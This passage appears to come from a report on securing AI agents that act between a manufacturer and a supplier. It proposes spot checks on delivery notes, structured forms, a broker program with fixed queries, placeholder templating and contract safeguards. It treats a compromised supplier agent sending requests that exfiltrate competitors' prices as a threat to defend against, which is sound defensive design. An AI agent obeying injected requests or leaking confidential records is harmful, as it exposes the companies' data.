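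For example, the warehouse might count every delivery from a new supplier and a random one in ten from a supplier with a good record. If that supplier then falsified k delivery notes, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 52% for seven false notes and 90% for 22. But a single false note would go undetected nine times in ten, so the warehouse should still count any delivery large enough that a false note would do serious damage.

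### An arrangement for the manufacturer and supplier

The manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the supplier's agent out of its main store. It could give the agent a separate exchange area that holds only the supplier's delivery notes and copies of the specifications for the parts the supplier makes. A mistake in the permissions there couldn't expose competitors' prices, because the area doesn't contain any. The copies can go out of date, so software should replace them whenever the manufacturer changes a specification.

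The supplier's agent would then submit forms instead of free text. A delivery note might look like this:

```json
{
  "request": "file_delivery_note",
  "part_number": 20417,
  "quantity": 400,
  "arrival_date": "2026-12-08"
}
```

Each field accepts only a number, a date or a value from a fixed list, so none can hold a request to send prices. Reid and colleagues recommend such forms for reliability as well. They cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from agents failing to coordinate. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain text for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent guesses and books from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty field would have prompted a question.

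A form can still contain a false quantity, and the companies may interpret the same field differently. "Delivered" might mean that the goods left the supplier's warehouse or that they reached the manufacturer's, so the contract should define each term.

A broker would handle the forms. This would be an ordinary program, with no language model, that accepts only a few kinds of request:

| Request | What the broker checks | What it returns |
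|---|---|---|
| File a delivery note | The supplier makes this part, and every field is valid | A note number |
| Read a specification | The supplier makes this part | The current specification |
| Ask about a delivery | The supplier filed this note | "Pending", "matched" or "short" |

The broker runs a fixed query for each request and never gives the supplier's agent access to the database. Even an attacker with complete control of that agent could only file notes and read what the supplier is already allowed to see.

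Some messages, such as an explanation of how a shipment got damaged, won't fit a form. A person could read these, or an agent that can't access confidential records or change anything.

The manufacturer should also limit what its own agents can send. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which an agent writes with placeholders, and separate software fills in the real values. The internal agent could write "your agreed price is [OWN_PRICE]" without seeing any prices. The software would insert this supplier's price and reject a placeholder for a competitor's price. This works for routine letters, but not when the agent has to compare prices.

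The contract can address risks that the software can't. Reid and colleagues suggest joint tests, shared incident reports and logs in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the company to the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. The manufacturer could also ask for notice before the supplier changes its agent's model.

They also suggest a waiting period before a deal becomes final, so that people can cancel a mistake. The manufacturer could negotiate the same for cancellations, including the email to the rival bracket supplier. But the period has to be longer than it takes to notice an error. In that example, the warehouse didn't count the brackets until a week later, so one day would have been too short.
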